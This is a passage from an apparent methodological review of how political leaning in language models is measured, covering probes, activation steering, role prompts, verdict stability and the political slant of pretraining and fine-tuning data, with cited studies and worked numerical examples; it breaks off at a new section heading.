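A readout trained on American politicians may have learnt only American party labels. In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) repeated Kim and colleagues' experiment and added 695 members of the European Parliament from the 1999–2004 term, whose left–right scores, like the Americans', came from recorded votes. Nourji fitted new probes for the Europeans and asked whether the same attention heads predicted ideology in both legislatures.

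As a control, Nourji asked each model to reverse the letters in an American politician's name and trained probes on those activations. The prompt contains the name but no mention of politics. These are the rank correlations for the best head in each condition:

| Condition | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
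| US names only | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

The names alone account for most of the American result, as one would expect if the model links each name to a party. Party alone is enough for a score of about 0.75. American sessions from the same years as the European data scored between 0.80 and 0.87, so the older dates don't explain the weaker European scores. Nourji suggests that European members may appear less often in English training text.

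Nourji then ranked all the heads by how well they predicted ideology. The rankings for Congress and the European Parliament correlated with each other at 0.85 to 0.92, and with the ranking for the name-only control at 0.48 to 0.62. Nourji concludes that the models use partly the same structure for both political systems.

The control doesn't fully support that conclusion. The American and European prompts were almost identical, each asking for a statement by a named politician, while the control used a different task. The heads could therefore rank similarly because the prompts were similar. Training probes on the same political prompts to predict something else, such as the politician's age, would show how much of the overlap is political.

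Even if exactly the same heads encode American and European ideology, each head could encode the two along different directions. A researcher could test this by applying the American probe to European politicians without refitting it.

### When the model takes on a viewpoint

All these checks assume that the political meaning of a direction stays fixed while the question changes. Telling a model to adopt a viewpoint can break that assumption. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee tested this in *Persona Perspectives* (November 2026) by telling models to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. For comparison, they used an empty system prompt and one that asked for a helpful AI assistant.

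They built directions such as liberal–conservative and good–bad from pairs of opposite words, separately for each role, and measured where 9,493 common words fell on them. In Llama 3.1 8B with no system prompt, words' positions on these two directions were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Words nearer "liberal" tended to be nearer "good" under the liberal role (correlation 0.75), while words nearer "conservative" tended to be nearer "good" under the conservative role (0.79).

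The differences between the two roles were similar across eight models. They also resembled the differences between simple word models that the researchers had trained on liberal and conservative media. This suggests that the instruction elicits what the model has learned about how each camp associates ideas.

Kozlowski and colleagues then trained truth and morality probes with no role assigned, using only uncontroversial examples. They applied these fixed probes to disputed statements under each role. For actions conservatives would be expected to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% under the liberal role, depending on the type of probe. Under the conservative role it was between 67% and 97% for the same statements, so the change came from the role instruction.

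The probe stayed highly accurate on uncontroversial examples in nearly every case, so a researcher who checked it only on those would have concluded that it worked in both roles and missed the reversal on contested examples.

### What a reading under the default role means

With no role assigned, the same probes scored most liberal positions as true or acceptable, and the model's written answers also tended to endorse them. This is some evidence of a leaning, because the training examples contained no deliberate political contrast. But the factual claims covered topics such as climate change, where scoring the liberal claim as true may reflect accuracy rather than a leaning. In addition, GPT-5 mini wrote the disputed statements, and its wording may make one side's actions sound kinder than the other's.

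Stronger evidence would still describe the model only in its default role. A single sentence in the system prompt can reverse many of the readings, so "this model leans left" should mean that it leans left as an assistant under a stated system prompt. That can be worth knowing, because most users use the model in that role.

The leaning doesn't have to hold when the model is told to argue for the other side, but it should hold under small changes to the default, such as an empty prompt, a request to be a helpful assistant or a company's usual system prompt. Results can differ even among these. For example, the helpful-assistant prompt raised the correlation between the political and good–bad positions from 0.02 to 0.21.

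A model's role can also change during a conversation without anyone assigning a new one. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that information on the factual side of a direction at the start of a conversation could be on the non-factual side by the end. Representations of information relevant to the conversation changed, while those of generic information mostly stayed the same. A political readout should therefore be repeated after several turns on the issue, because a check on unrelated facts may not reveal the change.

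### How much the model's own verdicts vary

We can't expect a readout that predicts a model's verdicts to be steadier than the verdicts themselves. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how steady such verdicts are. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B who was at fault in 2,939 everyday disputes posted on Reddit, then changed either the story or the way they asked.

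| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant details added, removed or altered | 7.5% |
| A persuasive cue, such as "everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| A different narrative point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions or set options | 55.0% |

When nothing was changed, three runs still disagreed in 8.3% of cases, so irrelevant details had no more effect than ordinary randomness. Changing the point of view had an effect well above that level, although those rewrites also removed the forum's vocabulary. The last figure partly reflects classification error, because another model had to infer a verdict from free text. Two people doing the same task agreed on the exact category only 66.1% of the time.

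Without instructions, the models gave no verdict on 21.0% of the original stories, compared with 2.0% or less in two of the structured formats. This is relevant to the dispute about whether forced choices create positions. It also means a readout trained on forced verdicts may fail on a free reply because the task has changed, not because the model has a hidden position.

Verdicts were least stable when blame was shared or absent. Changes to the story flipped 54.0% of "no one at fault" verdicts and 50.6% of "everyone at fault" verdicts, but only 8.9% of those blaming the other person. Another passage in the paper gives 30.2% for "no one at fault". If the same pattern holds inside the model, readouts will be least reliable on the balanced dilemmas where models are most likely to hedge.

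Less variation doesn't always mean a better estimate of the same position, because whatever reduces the variation can also shift the results. When Debevc and colleagues let Qwen models reason before answering, the area covered by the models' compass results typically halved, but their average position also moved 0.33 points to the left on the economic axis.

### Why a constant answer is not a conviction

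Some models hardly vary their answers. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered three models along emotion directions while the models answered Germany's Wahl-O-Mat questionnaire. Qwen 2.5 7B kept the same answer on 89% of the statements and Gemma 2 9B on 95%. Only Mistral 7B's answers varied enough to be informative. Positive emotions pushed them left and negative emotions pushed them right, but the model's ranking of the parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions.

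The locked answers could come from firm convictions or from acquiescence, a tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented. To distinguish the two, the researcher also needs the model's answers to the negated statements.

An answer can also stay fixed while the preference behind it changes. If steering lowers the log-odds of "agree" from 8 to 2, the model still picks "agree". A model that gives "agree" 51% and "disagree" 49% will also return "agree" every time if the software always takes the most likely option. The log-odds show how narrow that choice is, but even a large margin may reflect a stock response the model learnt for that type of question.

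The scoring can then make a fixed answering habit look like a political leaning. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the Political Compass formula and found that always choosing the first option, "strongly disagree", gives an economic score of 0 and a social score of 4.36, which is clearly authoritarian. When they averaged over reversed orders and labels, a model that always chose the first position scored at the centre and looked moderate.

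The smallest model tested, Gemma 3 1B, also scored near the centre. With no persona, it chose a "strongly" option for 79% of the economic statements, but only 50% of its answers leaned left, the rate expected by chance. For Gemma 3 27B, 71% leaned left. The small model scored near the centre because its strong answers cancelled out, so neither their strength nor their average was evidence of a political view.

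## Testing whether the leaning affects what the model says

A readout can give the same score across wordings, languages and roles and still measure something that does not affect the reply. Steering can test whether there is an effect, but the test needs careful controls.

### Why a readable direction may do nothing

Let L be the log-odds that the model picks one answer over another. If we add a small push αd to an activation, then

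ΔL ≈ α (g · d)

where the gradient g lists how much L rises per unit increase in each entry of the activation. Nothing in a probe's training refers to g. The weights w only have to predict the labels, and they can do so from a part of the activation that has no influence on the answer.

Suppose activations have two entries, the probe's weights are w = (0.995, 0.1), and the gradient of L is g = (0, 2). A push of length 1 along w raises the probe's score by 1 and L by 0.2. A push of the same length along the second entry raises the score by 0.1 and L by 2.

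The Minerva probe, whose removal restored no correct answers, may have been a case of this kind. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) describes another. People often gamble differently after a loss on paper than after a loss they have settled. Walsh and Barkett could read from the activations of Gemma 3 4B whether an outcome in the prompt was on paper or settled. They then pushed the activations along the direction that separated the two while the model chose a wager of up to 1,000 Swiss francs. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they pushed towards "settled", but it also rose by 12 when they pushed the other way. The median change was zero at every strength.

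If the direction controlled the wager, it should have moved it in opposite ways. But when Walsh and Barkett asked the model just to classify each outcome, the strongest push towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%. Steering barely affected even the judgement it should have affected most, so it may have been too weak to test the wagers.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the direction of a truth probe with the gradient in Gemma 2 9B while the model judged statements under an instruction to deceive. They ranked sparse autoencoder features once by alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

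Removing 16 of the shared features flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. Removing 54 shared features flipped 27%. The shared features flipped more answers partly because the researchers chose them for their influence on the answer. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. Even so, the features that contributed most to the probe's score were mostly not the ones that mattered most to the answer, and the score moved most when the researchers removed the features that only the probe relied on.

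### What to compare the intervention with

If a push along a political direction makes a hedging model take a side, any push of that size might have done the same by disrupting the model. The usual control is to push equally far along a random direction. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered stories towards or away from social events and found that a random direction also lowered the rate of such events, by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The direction from the paper's probe still moved the rate much further than the random one, by 18 to 34 points.

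One random direction is a limited control. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the cosine similarity between a random direction and the gradient typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 1/64. Most random directions therefore have little direct effect on any particular choice, and the leaning direction can easily have a larger one. A stricter control is a direction trained on something unrelated to politics, such as the difference between formal and informal writing, and scaled to the same length as the leaning direction.

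The text must also remain fluent. Tiwari and colleagues interpreted flips only while the model kept answering "true" or "false", and they checked that removing the shared features took away just 5.7% of the activation's length. For free text, readers who don't know the direction of the push should rate fluency separately from stance. The test should also include non-political questions, such as how to cook a steak, to check whether a leftward push changes those answers too.

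When steering fails to change an answer, researchers need to check whether the steering method works at all. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a test that pushed activations at the answer position towards a different answer, which should have been an easy change to make. The push altered none of 400 answers, so the researchers treated their other steering results as uninterpretable. A political study could run the same check on questions where the model openly takes sides. If steering can't change those answers, its failure to change a hedge is little evidence that the leaning has no effect on what the model says.

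The probe that best detects a leaning may steer the model poorly. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work on truthfulness in which the difference of means steered better than logistic regression, although logistic regression often classifies better. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that steering often worked best at an earlier layer than probing, before the model had committed to a word, though one of its models was an exception. Researchers should try several layers and more than one kind of direction before concluding that a leaning has no effect.

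With lettered options, a push may make the model write "A" whichever answer that letter labels. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) separates this effect from an effect on the answer itself by changing which letter labels which answer. In a political test, the push should favour the same position after the letters are swapped.

### What steering can't show about the starting point

Even a successful, well-controlled experiment shows only that the direction can change what the model says, not that the model already leaned that way. Kim et al. and Tam pushed models both ways, which could also happen with a model that has no preference.

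Suppose model A has no preference on abortion, with log-odds of 0, and model B favours legal abortion, with log-odds of 1.5. A push raises or lowers the log-odds by 2.

| | Pushed right | Unsteered | Pushed left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A supports legal abortion | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Model B supports legal abortion | 38% | 82% | 97% |

Both models usually support legal abortion when steered left and usually oppose it when steered right. The evidence for B's leaning is in the unsteered column.

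Removal is more informative than addition, because it tests what was already there. Since a score of zero isn't neutral, the researcher should move the activation to a calibrated midpoint m, such as the one from mirrored pairs of partisan replies:

x′ = x + (m − x · d)d

where d has length 1. If this takes model B from 82% to about 50%, while equal-sized changes along other directions do not, then the leaning along d was affecting the choice. For a model that hedges, the researcher can look for the same change in a later forced choice, or in how much space a balanced reply gives each side.

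### Where one political direction carried over

Kim and colleagues tested their steering on short political statements. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) examined whether the same kind of direction affects other political tasks. Zhang built the directions from lawmakers' voting scores, as Kim and colleagues had, and steered between 8 and 96 attention heads in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

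In one task, Llama 2 had to label 240 statements as liberal or conservative. GPT-4o mini had written them for Zhang in the voices of 40 lawmakers. Llama 2 labelled most of them conservative when steered left and most of them liberal when steered right. Zhang compares this to a change in point of view, since a text looks more conservative to a reader further to the left.

Qwen mostly followed the same pattern, but Llama 3.1 mostly did the reverse and called more statements liberal when steered left. Steering could have just made Llama 3.1 more likely to write the word "liberal". That doesn't explain Llama 2's labels, which moved the opposite way, so Llama 2's result is better evidence that the direction affects political judgement.

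The strength of the effect is hard to judge. Zhang reports correlations between the push and the average label, which measure how steadily the labels moved rather than how far. Each correlation is based on seven steering strengths. Llama 2's correlations ranged from −0.72 to −0.99 depending on the number of heads, while Llama 3.1's was −0.55 with 32 heads and 0.94 with 64. Under the paper's stated coding, with liberal as the higher number, Llama 2's pattern would give a positive correlation, so the calculation probably used the reverse coding. Zhang describes no comparison with random directions.

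The effect mostly did not carry over to simulated voting. The prompts asked who the model would vote for "as a liberal" or "as a conservative", with Joe Biden and Donald Trump as the options. In the liberal role, all three models chose Biden almost regardless of steering. In the conservative role, Llama 3.1's choices shifted as expected, Qwen's hardly changed, and Llama 2 chose Biden more often when steered right.

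Zhang infers that voting depends on more than the direction for political discourse. In a University of Chicago master's thesis with the same main title, Zhang (2026) adds two possible explanations. The assigned role may already have pushed the activations so far that steering could add little, or post-training may have made conservative outputs less stable.

A simpler reason may be the wording of the task. "As a liberal, who would you vote for?" has an expected answer whatever the model's own leaning, so a model that keeps answering "Biden" is following the prompt correctly. A better test would drop the assigned role. Gurgurov and colleagues came closer to this by using Political Compass statements, and their steering did change Llama 3.1's answers in English. But they computed the steering direction from differences of means, while Zhang used probe weights, so the results may differ because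 of the direction as well as the task.

Zhang's third task is the most relevant to non-answers. Llama 2 had to rewrite the 240 statements in politically neutral language, and GPT-5 rated the results. The rewrites shifted in the direction of the push. In one example, when pushed left, the model added "systemic oppression" to a sentence about transgender students while presenting the rewrite as neutral. Pushing the model along a direction can therefore tilt text that it is supposed to keep balanced. But Zhang used a strength of 30 for both the leftward and rightward pushes, and had excluded that strength from the voting task because it often made the text incoherent. The printed example of a rightward rewrite also becomes incoherent.

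The thesis also applies the text-trained direction to images. In Qwen3-VL, scores for official portraits of members of Congress correlated at 0.54 with the members' voting scores. Zhang acknowledges that the model may recognise the politicians, and suggests instead training a probe on party manifestos and testing whether it works on politicians' names and portraits.

### Does a refused role reflect a guardrail or a lack of knowledge?

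Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, proposes that a model may take one political role but refuse the opposite one because it lacks the internal features it needs to reason from the refused viewpoint, rather than because it has a leaning. Kabir uses *ideological depth* to mean how reliably a model can adopt opposing political viewpoints, combined with how many political features it has.

Kabir gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B a set of 126 two-option political questions. The models answered as themselves, as a liberal or as a conservative, with and without arguments for either side. Llama often refused the conservative role, particularly on contentious social issues, while Gemma usually answered. Similarly, steering Gemma towards conservative answers made it give more of them, while steering Llama the same way mainly made it refuse more often. When Kabir tried steering at every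 layer, Gemma's probability of a liberal answer ranged from nearly 100% down to 45%, and Llama's only from 96% to 80%.

Kabir then counted active features, using sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 features for each model. Across the questions, 18,458 features were active in Gemma and 4,412 in Llama. Gemma had 7.3 times as many active features per question as Llama. When Kabir removed 71 of Gemma's political features, Gemma refused much more often on most topics. Kabir concludes that a refusal can come from a lack of capability.

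The feature counts are weak evidence for this. They include every feature active on a political question, even those unrelated to politics. They also depend on how many features can be active at once in each autoencoder, and Llama's autoencoder came from the base model. When Kabir kept only features that were stronger for one side's answers than the other's, Gemma had 334, twice Llama's 167. Llama's selected features had a larger average effect on the next word, although the single strongest feature was Gemma's.

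The removal experiment is closer to a causal test, but Kabir does not describe removing 71 unrelated features for comparison. Any missing answer counted as a refusal, so general damage to the model would also have raised the refusal rate. Kabir acknowledges that in some of the new failures the model did not follow instructions, though these were less common than standard safety replies.

Llama also wrote conservative arguments under Tam's steering, so it probably doesn't lack conservative content. It may still be worse at choosing the conservative option on Kabir's questions, or Kabir's steering may have been too weak for it. The same multiplier can steer the two models by different amounts when their vectors and activations differ in length.

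A researcher could better separate the explanations by asking Llama which option most American conservatives would choose. If Llama answers correctly on the topics where it refuses to play the role, it has the relevant knowledge, and a learned restriction on role-play becomes more likely. If it does badly at both the question and the role-play, Kabir's explanation gains support. Neither result would show which side the model favours, because a restriction or a gap in knowledge can produce one-sided refusals without a leaning.

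### Probes that may track the likely answer

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, offer a different account of what probes detect. An *answer basin* is the set of all replies that give the same answer, however they word it. Its *mass* is their total probability:

m(a) = sum of P(reply) over all replies that give answer a

The hypothesis covers two points in a reply. Just before the model answers, a direction in its activations tracks how concentrated the probability is on a few answers:

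C = Σ m(a)²

Just after an answer, another direction tracks how likely that answer was. On this account, a probe for correctness or bias works when the answers labeled positive are also more likely.

To separate the effect of the label from the effect of likelihood, Yu and colleagues trained correctness probes on pairs of right and wrong answers, with the right answer always labelled "correct". In one condition, the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, and in the other, a lower probability. They compared both sets of probes with a baseline that picks the answer whose text has the highest average log-probability. On new questions, the probes from the first condition beat this baseline and those from the second did worse than it, in all 12 combinations of four models and three tests.

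They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which was more likely. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe picked the right answer to 78% of new science questions, compared with 50% for the baseline. Its training data contained no correct answers, so it can't have learnt correctness from the labels.

Steering could also have the opposite of its intended effect. Yu and colleagues built a vector for Gemma 3 4B by subtracting the activations for wrong answers from those for correct ones. Adding the vector helped whichever answer was already more likely, even when that answer was wrong, more than it helped the other.

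The evidence is strongest for base models choosing from a fixed list of answers. When an instruction-tuned Qwen model worked through arithmetic problems in free text, training on conflicting pairs lowered the probe's accuracy only from 79% to 71%. Political hedges are even less like what the main experiments tested. The tests of concentration on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, offered only the two substantive answers, so the models couldn't hedge.

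### If the likeliest reply is a hedge

Suppose an assistant asked about legal abortion hedges 90% of the time, supports it 7% of the time and opposes it 3% of the time. Before the reply, C is 0.90² + 0.07² + 0.03² = 0.82. C is the same for an assistant that supports legal abortion 90% of the time, hedges 7% and opposes it 3%. The hypothesis therefore predicts that a probe that detects concentration would give both assistants the same score. A researcher who had trained the probe to tell firm verdicts from uncertain ones could conclude that the first assistant was withholding a verdict.

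A left–right probe may measure how likely an answer is instead of its political leaning. Suppose the researcher trained the probe on the assistant's own answers to questions that it answers openly, and the left-wing answer was usually the likelier one. The "left" end of the probe could then mean "likely". If so, when the probe is read after the reply, a hedge should score as the most left-wing answer because it is the likeliest one. To check, the researcher could score the same hedge on questions where the assistant nearly always hedges and on questions where it rarely does. If the score follows how common the hedge is, the probe is probably measuring likelihood.

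The hypothesis predicts that steering the model towards "likely" multiplies the probabilities of likelier answers by a larger factor. Suppose steering raises each probability to the power 1.5 and then rescales them all to total 100%.

| Reply | Before the push | After the push |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 90% | 97.3% |
| Support | 7% | 2.1% |
| Oppose | 3% | 0.6% |
| Support as a share of verdicts | 70% | 78% |

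The push makes the model hedge more, but it also shifts the remaining verdicts towards support. Someone looking only at those verdicts might take it for a push to the left. On a question where opposition was initially more likely than support, the same push would shift them towards opposition. A real left–right direction should move verdicts the same way on both kinds of question.

The assistant could have a leaning even if the hypothesis is true. If it is consistently more likely to express support than opposition across many wordings, it tends towards one side, even though it is more likely to hedge than to do either. But a researcher can measure this tendency from the output probabilities, and a probe that only reproduces them adds no information about what lies behind the hedge.

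### Reading the combined results

In the table below, *decodable* means that the probe separates left-wing from right-wing material it wasn't trained on, including replies in the assistant's style. *Steerable* means that pushes in opposite directions move the stance in opposite ways, by more than control pushes, without harming fluency or changing non-political answers. The last test is whether the unsteered score, taken before any options appear in the prompt, predicts the model's later forced choices across wordings and option orders.

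| Decodable? | Steerable? | Predicts the forced choice? | What the pattern permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The best case for a leaning in the role tested. Moving the score to neutral should also weaken the choice. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model can use the direction to write for either side. Its unsteered score is not evidence of a leaning. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The score forecasts the choice but may not cause it. It could track the topic or the likelier answer, or the researcher may have steered at the wrong layer. |
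| Yes | No | No | The probe has probably found knowledge or slant that doesn't affect these answers, provided the same push works on questions the model answers openly. |
| No | Yes | No usable score | The push can produce a stance, but there is no evidence that the model had one beforehand. |
| No | No | No usable score | This method has found no leaning. One could still exist in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. |

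## Comparing the leaning with the base model and the training data

A score that passes all three tests still doesn't show where the leaning came from. The model may have learnt it from the pretraining text, and post-training only stopped the model from stating it. Or post-training may have produced it. To find out, a researcher can take an internal score and a stated answer from both the base model and the post-trained one, and compare all four with the stance of the training documents.

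Suppose the pretraining documents on rent control lean left, and the assistant hedges in free text but picks the left-wing option in a forced choice. The scores below come from just before the answer and are calibrated separately for each model.

| Base model | Post-trained model | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Score and answers lean left | Score leans left | Pretraining produced the leaning, and post-training taught the model to hedge. |
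| Score and answers near neutral | Score leans left | Post-training produced the leaning, so the fine-tuning documents should lean left too. |
| Score leans left, answers mixed | Score leans left | The base model already represented the position, and post-training changed how its answers use it. |
| Score and answers lean left | Score near neutral | Post-training weakened the leaning or moved it to a direction that the probe misses. |
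| Score leans right, answers lean left | Score leans right | The probe is probably measuring something else, such as style. |

A match with the documents isn't enough by itself, because the model may have learnt left-wing arguments well without tending to take their side.

### Why a base model has no single answer

The base model's stated answer is the hardest of the four to measure, because it is an average over the voices in which the model might continue the prompt:

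P(support) = Σ P(voice | prompt) × P(support | voice)

Suppose a progressive columnist would support rent control 90% of the time and a conservative one 10% of the time. If the prompt makes the model equally likely to write as either columnist, it supports rent control in 50% of its continuations. If different wording makes it 80% likely to write as the progressive, the figure rises to 74%, although the model's weights are the same.

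A base model's measured leaning can change with the wording of the prompt. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) put 89 political statements to 11 models in 30 different ways. The base version of Llama 2 7B came out moderately left-wing when the prompt was "Give your opinion on the provided statement", but far to the right when it was "Please respond to the provided statement". The assistant models mostly varied less across prompts.

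Post-training could change a model's stated answer just by making the assistant's voice much more likely than others. Internal scores have the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues found that post-training gives some of Claude's representations the assistant's point of view, so scores from the base and post-trained models may describe different speakers. A fair comparison should give both models the same text, use several openings (including a transcript of a conversation with an assistant), and report the spread as well as the average.

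### What questionnaires found in base models

The first large comparison suggested that pretraining leaves models politically neutral. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 assistants and five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 series. Most tests placed most of the assistants, but not the base models, left of centre.

Rozado rightly called the base-model result inconclusive. On average, 42% of the base models' replies were invalid, compared with 11% for the assistants. The program that matched replies to the permitted answers agreed with Rozado's reading 93% of the time for assistants, but only 56% for base models. Such errors move a score towards the centre. If a model's real answers average −0.4 on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and half of the recorded answers are effectively random, the measured average is −0.2.

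A year later, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) added three measures that don't require a model to pick an option: its use of phrases typical of each party in Congress, the slant of its policy recommendations, and the sentiment of its text about public figures. Base models still scored near the centre on the questionnaires but leaned mildly left on all three new measures. Rozado suggests that incoherent answers may have hidden the lean in the questionnaires, though incoherent text could also have distorted the new measures.

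Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest recent evidence that base models are politically neutral in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They gave policy questions from a large survey of American voters to the base and assistant versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On a scale from about −5 (strongly Democratic) to 5 (strongly Republican), the base models scored within a point of voters who favoured neither party, except for Llama, which scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions. All three assistants scored close to voters who call themselves strong Democrats. On the 2022 questions, the assistant version of Qwen scored 3.4 points further left than its base version, and the assistant version of Llama scored 1.0 point further left.

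Aldahoul and colleagues found that the base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the assistants were about as consistent as strong partisans. They conclude that post-training introduces the partisan pattern or greatly amplifies it. The base models' mix might come from the many authors of the pretraining text. It might also come from acquiescence, because a model that supports nearly every proposal will look mixed if the survey contains both liberal and conservative proposals. The researchers reversed the order of the options and found that the base version of Mistral Nemo always chose the first one. That check would not detect acquiescence, because an acquiescent model would support the proposals in either order.

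### Which way the training documents lean

Neutral base models are surprising because Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that pretraining text is not politically balanced. They sampled the training data of three open models, OLMo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B, leaving out subsets of code and mathematics. Two language models then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

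| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example dialogues) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
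| DPO mix | OLMo 3, preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The fine-tuning data contain a smaller share of political documents than the pretraining data, but those documents are much more one-sided.

The exact ratios depend on the classifier. On a test set of human-labelled news articles, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true skew could be larger. It also marked 14% of the neutral articles as political. That error must be far less common on ordinary web pages, since the classifier marked only 6% of Dolma 3 as political. But even if it wrongly marked just 1% of the neutral pages, those errors would make up about a sixth of the documents it marked as political.

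As a check, Ceron and colleagues looked at which news outlets the political documents came from. In the three pretraining datasets that record web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of the documents from 94 major American outlets. This supports the direction of the skew, which may have a simple cause, since 74 of those outlets, or 79%, are left-leaning. A dataset that drew equally on all 94 would show nearly the same imbalance without any political filtering.

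The fine-tuning data may contain another kind of slant. One of its frequent political topics has the keywords "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful", which sounds like an assistant refusing an offensive request. If the classifier counts some refusals as political documents, a model trained on them could learn both a slant and a way of not answering from the same examples.

### How closely the answers follow the documents

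Ceron and colleagues then compared the documents with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as environmental protection, migration, and law and order. For the documents, GPT-5.4 mini labelled each stance, and the score for an issue was

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

For example, RefinedWeb has 839 documents that support stronger environmental protection and 217 that oppose it, so its score on that issue is 0.59. For the models, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice tools, with paraphrases, negations and 12 instructions. They sampled 2,160 answers to each statement and scored the answers from −1 (consistent opposition) to 1 (consistent support).

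| Model | Documents | Correlation over eight issues | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning | SFT mix | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after preference optimisation | DPO mix | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 final | DPO mix | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
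| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation is 0.88. Pythia's is not significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to its many invalid answers. But with only eight issues, Pythia's interval overlaps all the others, so we can't conclude that its answers match its training data less closely than the other models' answers match theirs. OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as its later checkpoints (the versions saved after each training stage), although its stance on two issues was too weak to be significant. Ceron and colleagues infer that the match between data and answers is already present after pretraining.

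Much of the 0.88 correlation comes from how the issues are coded, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that models copy their documents issue by issue. Support counts as left-wing for four of the policies and as right-wing for the other four. A model that leaned left by the same amount on every issue might score 0.5 on the first four and −0.5 on the rest. Its correlation with the RefinedWeb stances would be 0.91, higher than Falcon's, even though it had learnt nothing about the differences between issues. Recoding every issue so that a positive score means left would remove this effect.

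The result can't link a model to its own data either. The stances of the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.93 or more, so a model should match another model's training documents almost as well as its own. The correlation could reflect something common to most English web text.

Stance labels add further error. On 200 documents that people had also labelled, GPT-5.4 mini's average precision was 78%, and for law and order it was 69%. The two human annotators agreed only moderately on some issues.

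This finding conflicts less with that of Aldahoul and colleagues than it appears to, because correlation doesn't measure how strong stances are. If fine-tuning tripled every stance in a base model, the correlation between the model's stances and those in the documents would stay the same. OLMo 3's base model could therefore lean weakly left and its assistant strongly left, which would fit both studies. The studies also tested different models with different questions, so their base models may differ.

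Ceron and colleagues measured answers, not activations, and they acknowledge that a correlation can't show that changing the documents would change the model.

### Which training stage fixes an answer

*Value Drifts* (2025) followed models' stances on value-laden questions through post-training. It found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) brings a model's stances into line with the fine-tuning data, and that preference optimisation on widely used datasets then changes them little or not at all. Preference optimisation did shift them when the researchers built training pairs with a wider gap in values. If political stances behave the same way, the SFT mix, with its ratio of 6.29, is the first place to look for the source of a leaning that the base model lacks.

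The other study suggests that stable answers tend to be older. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked OLMo 3 7B to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. They asked each question directly 30 times, then placed it in 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They call a bias "deep" if the model's favourite answer remains its favourite in the scenarios, and "shallow" if it doesn't.

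Deep biases rose only from 9.8% of questions in the base model to 12.6% in the final one, while shallow biases rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. After supervised fine-tuning, the model shared its favourite answer with the base model on 62.3% of the questions with the deepest biases, but on only 20.7% of those with the shallowest. None of these questions was political, but the design would suit political questions and would show whether the stances that hold across wordings are the ones that date from pretraining.

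### Same information, different answer

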